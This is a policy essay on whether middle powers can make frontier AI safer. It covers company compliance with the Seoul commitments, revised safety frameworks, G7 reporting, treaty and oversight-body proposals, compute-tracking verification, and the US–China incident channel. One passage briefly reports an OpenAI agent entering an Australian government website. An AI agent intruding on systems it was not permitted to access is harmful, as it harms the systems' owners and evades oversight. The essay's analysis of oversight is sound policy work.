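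Newman (2026), an associate fellow at Chatham House, is sceptical for a different reason. In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Newman thinks companies have already taken the power that these states hope to win. Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual GDP and above Japan's. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because market value is what investors would pay for a company, GDP is what a country produces in a year, and Nvidia can't pass a law or close a market. But if companies do hold much of the power, these states have a reason to bargain with them directly, as the EU already does through its regulator.

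The sceptics are right to doubt that middle powers can build frontier models. Brookings itself estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most likely European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. The timetable is as serious a problem as the money. Europe's first gigafactories are due in mid-2028, and Noetra hopes to have its main robotics model around 2030. The frontier will have moved a long way by then.

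A country can refuse to buy a frontier model even if it has none of its own. For AI safety, the useful part of the argument for collective action is about purchasing, and the valuations of Mistral and Anthropic have little bearing on it. A listed company that has to justify a $1.5 trillion valuation needs European revenue more than it did when it was private. If several governments put the same testing requirement into their next cloud and AI contracts, Washington would find it harder to pressure them individually. They could start well before the first gigafactory opens.

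## Do shared statements change what governments and companies do?

Purchasing rules and market bans are mostly untried as ways of making frontier AI safer. Voluntary statements have a longer record. AI companies made safety promises to the White House in 2023 and to the British and South Korean governments in 2024, and the G7 adopted a code of conduct in 2023. Enough time has passed to see who followed through on these commitments, but the Paris Call of November 2026 is too recent to assess.

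### Telling an effect from a coincidence

A company can keep a promise without changing its behaviour if it promised something it was already doing. Suppose ten companies promise to publish a safety report, eight publish one, and six of those eight would have done so anyway. Compliance is 80%, but the promise changed the behaviour of only two companies. Researchers can't observe what companies would have done without the promise, so they have to infer it, for instance by comparing signatories with similar companies that didn't sign.

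*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies, but a high score doesn't necessarily show that a commitment changed what a company did. All 16 got credit for reporting what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, in many cases because they had no models that produce any.

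Published documents are easy to count, but a company can write a policy and ignore it. Access for outside testers is better evidence because it is harder to fake. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let the British government test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The British institute later got early access to many models, so at least some of the three probably did let it test theirs.

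A delayed release would be even more convincing, because it costs the developer money, but companies rarely explain why they moved a launch date. A new law shows that a government acted, but not that it did so because of a summit text.

### Twenty companies and a deadline

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised that before the Paris summit in February 2025 it would publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess and limit severe risks from its models. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets companies change their approach later as long as they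 publish their reasons.

MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined three days before the Paris summit opened: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies after the deadline. Ten had not done everything they promised, and six got an F. Anthropic's B- was the best grade, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the same results more favorably. It lists six companies as falling short of the commitments, four as partly meeting them and six as fully meeting them, even though no company got higher than a B-.

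More frameworks appeared later. The table uses the count in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research group that tests AI models.

| Home of the company | Signed | Published a framework by December 2025 | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | 0 | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| Other countries | 6 | 3 | Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |

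Only half of the companies based in middle powers published safety policies that METR counts: Cohere, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Naver in South Korea. METR doesn't count IBM's summary of its general AI practices or Samsung's framework for AI on its devices. Mistral, which is based in Paris, missed a deadline set by a summit held there.

Even so, the deadline probably did lead some companies to publish safety frameworks. METR compared three in August 2024 and listed eleven by early 2025, including a draft from xAI. The EU's Code of Practice, which asks for a similar document, did not exist yet. The summit cannot explain the earliest frameworks, since Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months. The summit is the most likely explanation for the frameworks from companies such as Amazon, Cohere and G42, though they may also have been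 copying competitors or preparing for European law.

Signing the Seoul commitments seems to have made no difference in China. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, and METR found that none of the five had published a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also finds no framework from the three signatories. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), which relies partly on companies' survey answers, lists Zhipu's framework as published, so METR's count may be off by one.

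### What the frameworks contain

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) and grouped the results into four equally weighted areas. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, based on scores of 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance. OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

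These numbers look worse than they are, because the researchers deliberately used a standard that no AI company was close to meeting. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 54%. The researchers work for SaferAI, which also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

A more serious limit is that the scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had substantially implemented its framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 without a model card after promising in that framework to share evaluation results. An outside review could settle whether a company has kept its commitments. G42 promises an annual external audit, and Anthropic promised a roughly annual review of whether it follows its procedures. But *Third-party compliance reviews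 for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that a company may choose to disclose nothing about a review, not even that it took place.

The Seoul text stresses that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but signatories' frameworks are particularly weak on this. Every framework scored below 25% for defining how much risk is acceptable, because companies tend to use words like "severe" without saying what would count. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds capability thresholds of some kind in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting a release in nine. Most signatories that published a framework therefore wrote the sections they had promised, but in terms that make a breach hard to prove.

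### Promises that companies rewrote

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded them in hacking tests, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. The company also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it may do so.

Google DeepMind made its definitions vaguer in the third version of its framework. It no longer gives a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration. It can also now justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Internal practice may not have changed at either company, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the revisions, and the Seoul text requires signatories to publish their reasons.

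Anthropic explained its decision when it dropped its pause commitment on 24 February 2026. It had previously committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under its new policy, Anthropic keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse but presents some stronger measures, such as security against theft by foreign governments, as recommendations for the whole industry. In place of the pause, it promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and publish a list of non-binding safety goals.

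Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for changing its policy: it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in regulation, and no company could carry out the strictest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, add that the old policy always contained an escape clause, which in later versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. They also argue that a company that has to pause at a threshold has a reason not to declare that it has reached it. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering more transparency in return.

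An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reports. On paper, the commitment was not unilateral, because fifteen other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had signed it in Seoul, and four more joined in 2025. Anthropic apparently did not expect them to keep it, which is a damaging judgement from the company whose framework scored highest.

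It is debatable whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitment. The company had promised to stop in the extreme case, but the text also allowed it to change its approach if it gave reasons, which it did. Under those terms, a company can abandon its promise as long as it explains why.

### The thresholds that governments were going to propose

Ministers in Seoul also hoped to have proposals for severe-risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit. The UK government announced that countries would develop them with companies and researchers, but no joint proposal seems to have resulted. Neither the later summit texts nor the September 2026 call includes a threshold.

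The companies promised that their thresholds would "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". Governments had agreed on no thresholds, so the companies had little to align with and set their own.

France's different priorities and the change of administration in Washington probably explain part of the failure. Anthropic's experience suggests that the task was also harder than ministers had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. If a developer can't tell whether its model exceeds a threshold the company set itself, 27 governments and the EU would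 have struggled to agree on one from outside. Developers can at least calculate more easily whether a model exceeds the training computation thresholds in European and Californian law.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched during its 2023 presidency. Its eleven commitments cover subjects such as risk management, data protection and transparency. Brookings reports that 57 countries now belong to a group that supports the process. Companies don't sign the code, but since February 2025 they have been able to report to the OECD on how they apply it.

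At the end of November 2026 the OECD list held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school have each filed two, and the Paris transport operator RATP has filed one. The list includes no reports from Meta, xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

Host governments seem able to influence who takes part. No French organisation filed a report in 2025, but ten did in 2026, more than from any other country. The increase followed the OECD's launch of a new version of the framework in Paris during France's G7 presidency. Getting organisations to keep their pledges was harder. At the launch, OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to file a report using the new version. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list. Mistral was among those that did not, although the OECD accepts reports at any time.

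OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* summarises the first 19 reports. All the organisations described several layers of protection, such as secure test environments and monitoring, but they were inconsistent in what they disclosed about training data. They said the exercise had helped them work out who was responsible for what. That effect is real but modest, and the evidence for it is self-reported, because the OECD publishes the reports without checking them.

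*Unmitigated?* (2026) describes a more basic gap. Reviewers found the first reports too general to compare or verify. The new reporting form still has no questions about which risks a company faces or which safeguard addresses each one, so a company could complete it without naming any risks.

Even the good practices in the reports may have causes other than the G7. Hersey (2025) notes in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A framework for measuring the G7's influence therefore also recorded the EU's influence.

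### Scoring the promises to the White House

The study by Wang and colleagues is the best source for a closer look at company conduct. It scores companies on the White House commitments. These were American, but one paragraph of the Seoul text repeats all eight in very similar words, so the scores are also a rough measure of how well companies have followed that paragraph.

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

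The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies had published nothing that earned a point on this measure, though some may have good security that they prefer not to describe. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

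The ten of these companies that also signed the Seoul commitments averaged about 63%, while the other six averaged less than 40%. That gap can't be credited to Seoul, because the ten include the largest American developers, which already had more practices to report. There is a similar gap within the White House group, where companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the first group's business better.

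### From voluntary wording to law

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice calls for its signatories to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. METR prints both rules beside passages from company frameworks, and the rules clearly resemble those frameworks and the Seoul text.

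The resemblance doesn't show that lawmakers got the idea from Seoul, because Anthropic had published its policy eight months before the summit, and ministers and legislators could each have borrowed from it separately. Anthropic says the principles behind such policies helped inform the Californian law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code, though it has an interest in saying so. Williams and Freund also call company frameworks a foundation for all three. Neither account credits the summit. Its influence is plausible but so far unproven. The case for it is strongest in the EU, where the duty to take international approaches into account gave the Code's drafters a reason to look at texts like Seoul's, though they might have written much the same Code without the summit.

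The link between a company's own commitments and its legal duties is better documented. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines gives developers a good reason to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal obligations, which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than its voluntary policy. Two months later Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped the pause commitment.

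Law may also get companies to do what a pledge did not. Mistral published no framework after Seoul, but it has signed the EU Code. If one of its models carries systemic risk, Mistral has to submit a framework to the AI Office, though the public may never see it.

### A substitute for rules, or the first draft of them?

Critics think voluntary statements let governments and companies look busy. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when nothing has changed. Britain's record partly supports this view. When Computer Weekly asked in May 2024 whether the government would make the companies' commitments mandatory, the responsible department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". More than two years later, Britain still had no law requiring developers to let its institute test their models.

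Defenders of shared statements can answer that governments need existing practices to base laws on. Before 2023 no company had published a frontier safety framework, so a law requiring one would have had no model. The White House commitments were explicitly temporary, and companies meant to keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. California and the EU later made such rules, but at the US federal level the temporary arrangement has lasted a long time.

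The defenders of shared statements have the better case on disclosure, and the critics on restraint. Companies published more after Seoul, and legislators then made some of that publication compulsory. But the most important promise in the Seoul text was not to build or release a model that is too dangerous, and the company that took such promises furthest has given it up. The frameworks required in California and under the EU Code let each developer decide what counts as too dangerous.

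Dates seem to matter more than strong wording. The companies' promise to publish had a deadline, named signatories and a result that outsiders could look up, and twelve of the twenty companies eventually published. The governments' promise on thresholds also had a date, but no government was responsible for producing a draft, so no particular government was at fault when none appeared.

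## Could middle powers build an AI treaty or institution of their own?

Several leaders and researchers have proposed a treaty or a standing institution, which would make somebody responsible for promises like the one on thresholds.

Middle powers could set up a body without the United States or China to compare test results and pass on warnings. A limit on how powerful models may become would depend on those two countries, because almost all the development it would restrict happens there. Some proposals are vague about which of the two they are for.

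### Carney's coalitions and his stability board

At Davos in January 2026, Mark Carney argued that the old rules-based order had broken down and that middle powers should stop pretending otherwise. He said that a country negotiating alone with a great power negotiates from weakness, so he wanted different coalitions for different problems, each with members that had enough in common to act. On AI, Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). His argument was about bargaining power and the supply of AI, and he proposed no safety rules.

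Canada's first step was an industrial plan, announced in early June, to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies, according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026). When an American order took two Anthropic models offline soon afterwards, Carney said it showed the need to "build out and diversify".

In September, Carney suggested modelling an AI safety board on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Solomon called it a "technology stability board". The board would evaluate models before release to make sure they worked as intended.

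Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created it in 2009, after the banking crisis, and its members include the American and Chinese financial authorities. It is not based on a treaty and cannot impose rules. Its members agree on standards, such as extra capital for the largest banks, and national regulators write them into their own rules. The members then review one another's progress.

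The AI proposal would be harder to carry out than the comparison with the FSB suggests, for two reasons. First, Solomon's board would examine models, whereas the FSB does not examine banks, so the board would need staff and access that most AI safety institutes lack. Second, FSB standards work because nearly every member already had a regulator that could discipline a bank, but few governments have one for frontier models. *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the FSB's current chair, told G20 finance ministers in August that many countries had no protocols for managing the development and release of advanced models.

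Carney hasn't settled who would belong. The G7 excludes China, but Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech* reports that in Saint-Pierre and Miquelon he named the United States, China, France and Canada as the leading AI countries and said they had to join forces. In November he shared his views with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. At a minimum, he wanted monitoring methods and shared lessons from AI incidents, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that the Canadian account of the meeting names no mechanism or timetable.

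He would therefore invite Washington and Beijing at the beginning, as the FSB did. An FSB without the United States, which regulates Wall Street, would not have been much use. But in 2009 the United States had just had a banking crisis and wanted the board to exist.

### An atomic agency for AI

In September, Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb proposed an institution that Støre compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Their proposal is much weaker than the comparison suggests, because it gives the new body no right to inspect anything.

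A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and IAEA inspectors audit the material by measuring, sealing and filming it. They question any discrepancy. The method works because a bomb needs material that is scarce and physical. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept these inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the facilities they choose.

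An AI agency, by contrast, would mainly need to inspect the United States and China. Inspecting a country with no frontier developer, such as Norway, would achieve very little. The IAEA is also a poor precedent for an initiative led by middle powers. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, the Soviet Union joined at the start, and the United States and the Soviet Union did most of the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

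The UN General Assembly could create a body by majority vote, with no state able to veto it. The body could publish standards and hold meetings, but it could not inspect a laboratory without the consent of the state concerned. A right to inspect would require a treaty, which would bind the United States and China only if they ratified it.

Støre and Stubb also want the body to convene states when models cross capability thresholds. This would not require new inspectors, because the European Commission already receives notice when a model crosses the EU's computing threshold, possibly months before release, and could ask for a meeting on that basis. The AI Act's confidentiality rules would limit what the Commission could tell other states.

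### What Montreal produced

Before the Canada–EU summit in late October, a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged the two sides to outline a Middle Power Charter, modelled on Roosevelt and Churchill's 1941 Atlantic Charter. The Canadian technology writer Don Tapscott wanted it to cover AI. His *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) proposes an alliance of Canada, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Australia and others. Each member would keep enough computing power and data under its own control to run its hospitals and financial system in a crisis. Members would share the rest, including large computing facilities and work on advanced models, under common technical standards.

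Tapscott concedes that middle powers "obviously cannot force American or Chinese laboratories to stop". He proposes that they agree on principles, apply these to their own companies first, and use their economic and diplomatic weight to seek wider agreements. They could also license and independently inspect the most powerful systems, and require companies to disclose dangerous abilities and serious failures. The alliance could apply these rules to American developers by making licensing a condition of doing business in its members' markets.

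The summit produced a Canada–EU Alliance for the Future on 30 October. *EU, Canada launch new alliance for future with deals on defense* (News, 2026) reports that the two sides intend to cooperate on trusted cloud services, computing capacity, data, AI models and AI applications. Canada also joins the European body that shares supercomputers, and the partners finished the main negotiations on a digital trade agreement. None of the AI measures reported in the press covers testing frontier models or warning one another of incidents, and neither side accepted an obligation that an inspector could check.

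Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had suggested "associate membership" of the EU for Canada, but Germany reportedly led resistance to the idea, and the statement omits the phrase. Instead, the leaders plan to define an "ever-closer association", short of membership, by their 2027 summit (The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG*). Carney hopes to settle the details by June, after more talks in the spring (AM800 CKLW's *Carney pursuing 'associate' EU membership* (2026)).

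That negotiation may matter more for AI safety than the AI terms do. Canada has no frontier AI law. If closer association led it to adopt the EU's rules for general-purpose models, a developer that refused to comply would lose both markets. Nobody has announced such a plan, and the digital trade agreement is mainly meant to help data and services flow, not to add conditions.

### Two drafts against superintelligence

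Some researchers want to stop developers from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Two published plans would do this by international agreement, but they differ on who has to begin.

The first comes from Conjecture and ControlAI, a company and a campaign group in London, and starts with the middle powers. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, describes it as an honest account of what stopping American development from outside would take. Middle powers would unite behind the global goal of preventing superintelligence, then coerce the United States, a former ally, into the agreement by threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure.

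The coalition would also have to know what American and Chinese laboratories were building. Neither country would admit the coalition's inspectors, so it would depend on intelligence, and many of its likely members get much of their intelligence from the United States. Leicht also objects that the plan offers no way to back out and large rewards for any member that defects. Washington could offer one country early access to the next model or tariff relief, leaving the others to face retaliation with less protection.

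The second plan would put the US and Chinese governments in charge from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". That would probably include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply chipmaking machines and memory. The plan relies on security guarantees, access to AI for permitted uses and the threat of sanctions to get every other country to join.

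This order is based on how much time each halt would gain. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A middle power that stopped alone would gain no time, because others are already ahead of it.

Their main rule limits the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

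| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The prohibition begins at a tenth of the EU's training compute threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's for a frontier model. A model with about 11 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the limit, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model from January 2025, at about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but new ones above the limit would be illegal.

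Verification depends on chips, the closest equivalent in AI to uranium. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building.

A rough calculation shows what that last number does. Assume that an H100 manages about 10^15 useful operations a second, so that 16 of them manage 1.6 × 10^16. A hidden cluster of that size would pass the monitoring threshold after about a week:

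10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6 × 10^5 seconds

Reaching the prohibited level would take a hundred times as long, or about two years. Small-scale cheaters could therefore avoid the approval process fairly easily but would struggle to train anything forbidden. Better algorithms weaken these limits because they let a developer get more ability out of the same number of operations. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, and checks compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because finding out what a researcher is thinking about is much harder than counting chips.

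Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The agreement would mean giving up the American lead and forgoing useful AI, and its inspections might leak secrets. A further drawback for middle powers is that two governments would have formal control over everyone else's AI research. India, which has long rejected the two classes of member in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would probably object. But the draft at least begins with the governments that could stop frontier development, if that is the aim.

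| Proposal | Members | Obligations | Verification | How the US and China would join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology stability board | Unsettled; first discussed in the G7 | None stated | The board evaluates models before release | By invitation at the start |
| Norwegian and Finnish institution | UN members | Common standards; meetings at thresholds | To be "enabled"; no right to inspect | Like any other UN member |
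| Tapscott's AI alliance | Canada, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Australia and others | Share computing; license powerful systems | Independent inspection | Later, under economic and diplomatic pressure |
| Canada–EU Alliance for the Future (agreed) | Canada and the EU | Cooperate on computing and AI | None for AI safety | No route |
| Conjecture and ControlAI | Middle powers | Prevent superintelligence | Intelligence, in practice | Under threat |
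| Scher and colleagues | As many states as possible | No training above 10^24 operations; limits on research | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews | As founders |

### The channel that Washington and Beijing built

The United States and China began to discuss AI risk in 2026, but without the middle powers. Trump and Xi discussed AI at their May summit in Beijing, and officials planned talks for September, the first on AI under Trump's administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and China did not immediately respond, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

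The leaders met in Washington later that week. The White House then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet, which scheduled the next exchange for no later than November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

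Before the meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, while Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep it under human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). A telephone line suits both positions because it commits neither country to changing its models.

By mid-November the channel still wasn't working. Reuters' sources, cited by VOA, said the two sides had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. The leaders went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and a human should always be involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced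 a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

The two governments agreed to warn each other and to keep humans involved in major military operations. They have not announced a common definition of an incident, a testing requirement or a threshold. Nothing published requires either of them to tell a third country about an incident, even if an American or Chinese AI agent has entered that country's computers.

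The middle powers deserve little credit for the channel, because Washington and Beijing had planned their talks since the spring, and Bessent made his proposal the day before Norway and Finland published their call. The channel is fragile. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes analysts who expect China to respond to further restrictions with its own. A dialogue that depends on two leaders getting on could end quickly, and that is a good argument for having even a weaker second forum.

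### What the landmine treaty changed

The usual precedent for a treaty without the great powers is the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a ban within fourteen months. Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa and others then took the talks out of the UN disarmament conference, where any member could block them. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea. The other governments refused and went ahead without the United States. Russia and China also stayed out.

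American conduct did move towards the norm, but the treaty was not the only cause. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and it stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty. Presidents have since tightened and loosened the policy several times. In November 2024 Joe Biden, who had tightened it, approved sending such mines to Ukraine. China says it no longer exports them. Russia has laid them on a vast scale in Ukraine.

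The treaty had a much larger effect on its members, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Legal trade in mines has almost disappeared, and most countries that once made them have stopped. But the treaty's hold on its members has begun to weaken. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left by early 2026 because they feared Russia, which hasn't joined. Finland, Estonia and Latvia also signed the September call on frontier AI.

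Frontier AI is harder to address by treaty than anti-personnel mines were. Armies had substitutes for mines and could give them up with little loss, while the American government regards frontier AI as a source of growth and military power. Photographs of injured children made the harm of mines obvious, but the worst harms from AI are still predictions. Each country that joined the mine treaty also reduced the danger a little, which would not be true of an AI treaty.

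The Ottawa treaty's rule for when it takes effect is worth copying. It required 40 ratifications, from any states, and the treaty was in force by March 1999. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states it names ratify it. Several have not, including the United States and China, and after thirty years it is still not in force.

An AI treaty could make a similar mistake with computing power. If it took effect only when its members held half of the world's AI compute, it could not take effect without the United States, which has most of it. If it instead required a set number of ratifications, the middle powers could start on their own, but their agreement would cover less than a fifth of the hardware.

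### Military AI: more caution and fewer signatures

The Netherlands and South Korea tried the opposite method with military AI, keeping the text voluntary and mild so that the great powers would keep taking part.

| Summit | Governments that endorsed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 that attended | No | No |

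The first text was a short call for responsible use. Later texts added detail on human control and testing but were still non-binding. China dropped out first, followed by the United States and many smaller countries, while Canada, Germany, France and Britain stayed. Keeping a text non-binding does not guarantee that a great power will remain, and the change of government in Washington probably mattered more than anything the drafters did.

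The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026 probably owes little to these summits, even though their central theme was human responsibility for the use of force. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both armies have their own reasons not to let software start a war. The summits may have helped officials settle on a common vocabulary, but no public evidence shows that they changed what either country deployed.

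The case of military AI is closer to frontier AI than landmines are, since the United States and China lead in both and neither wants outsiders to inspect its systems. It suggests that the two countries will accept a rule when each fears the other's accidents, and that they would rather agree on it between themselves.

### Leicht's case for national interests

Anton Leicht thinks AI safety advocates in middle powers are working on the wrong problem. They assume the main danger comes from development in the United States and China, so they look for ways to influence it from Brussels, London or the UN. He argues that this was always doubtful and is now untenable.

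His first reason is that it doesn't work. A developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the American government for help, and no US administration will let foreigners decide what it does about AI. He doubts a Democratic one would be much different. He also thinks the quiet conditions in which earlier European rules spread are gone.

He also thinks the attempt does damage. American safety advocates now have to deny that they want to import European rules. Advocates in middle powers lose credibility at home because they seem to be asking their governments to spend scarce leverage on a global cause. Some of them have been reluctant to support European computing centres and frontier models because they fear adding another competitor to the AI race, which makes them poor allies for a government worried about its economy.

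Leicht proposes instead to help middle powers cope with AI they cannot control. Criminals may attack rich middle powers early because those governments are less prepared. A government that can't regulate the models would have to pay for defences, and European rearmament offers money and a political opening for that. Middle powers are also badly placed if AI moves income from their workers to American companies, because they can't tax those companies as Washington can. A country that feels sufficiently threatened might start a conflict, or do itself ruinous harm by cutting off chip supplies. In his view, middle powers can regain influence over AI development only by becoming strong enough to be taken seriously.

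This seems right as a criticism of the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, because few voters in Spain or Canada would support a threat to sabotage American infrastructure. The argument is less convincing against more modest agreements, for reasons that come partly from Leicht's own concern with national interest.

Better defences might have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Australian government's website. A quick warning would have helped too, but Australia couldn't produce one by itself because the developer had the facts. Similarly, the British institute's early access to American models gives Britain time to patch its systems, but the institute lost some of that access when Washington objected. Resilience at home depends on information from abroad, so even a government that cared only about its own citizens would want rules on incident reporting and access to models.

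Leicht also expected European enforcement to be unrealistic once it became burdensome. The Commission has since used its powers to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Washington has not stopped it. This only partly answers Leicht, because a demand for documents is a small burden on a developer. The first large fine or order to withdraw a model will properly test his prediction.

Another reply is that a draft should be ready for when leaders decide to act, as Scher and colleagues propose. The G20, for example, built the FSB within months of a crisis. Leicht objects that people who make this argument never explain how the United States would come to agree. They can't, but nobody in 2006 could have explained how Washington would come to support a global board for banks either. Keeping a draft ready takes little effort, and a government could do it without the loud campaigning that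 causes the resentment Leicht describes.

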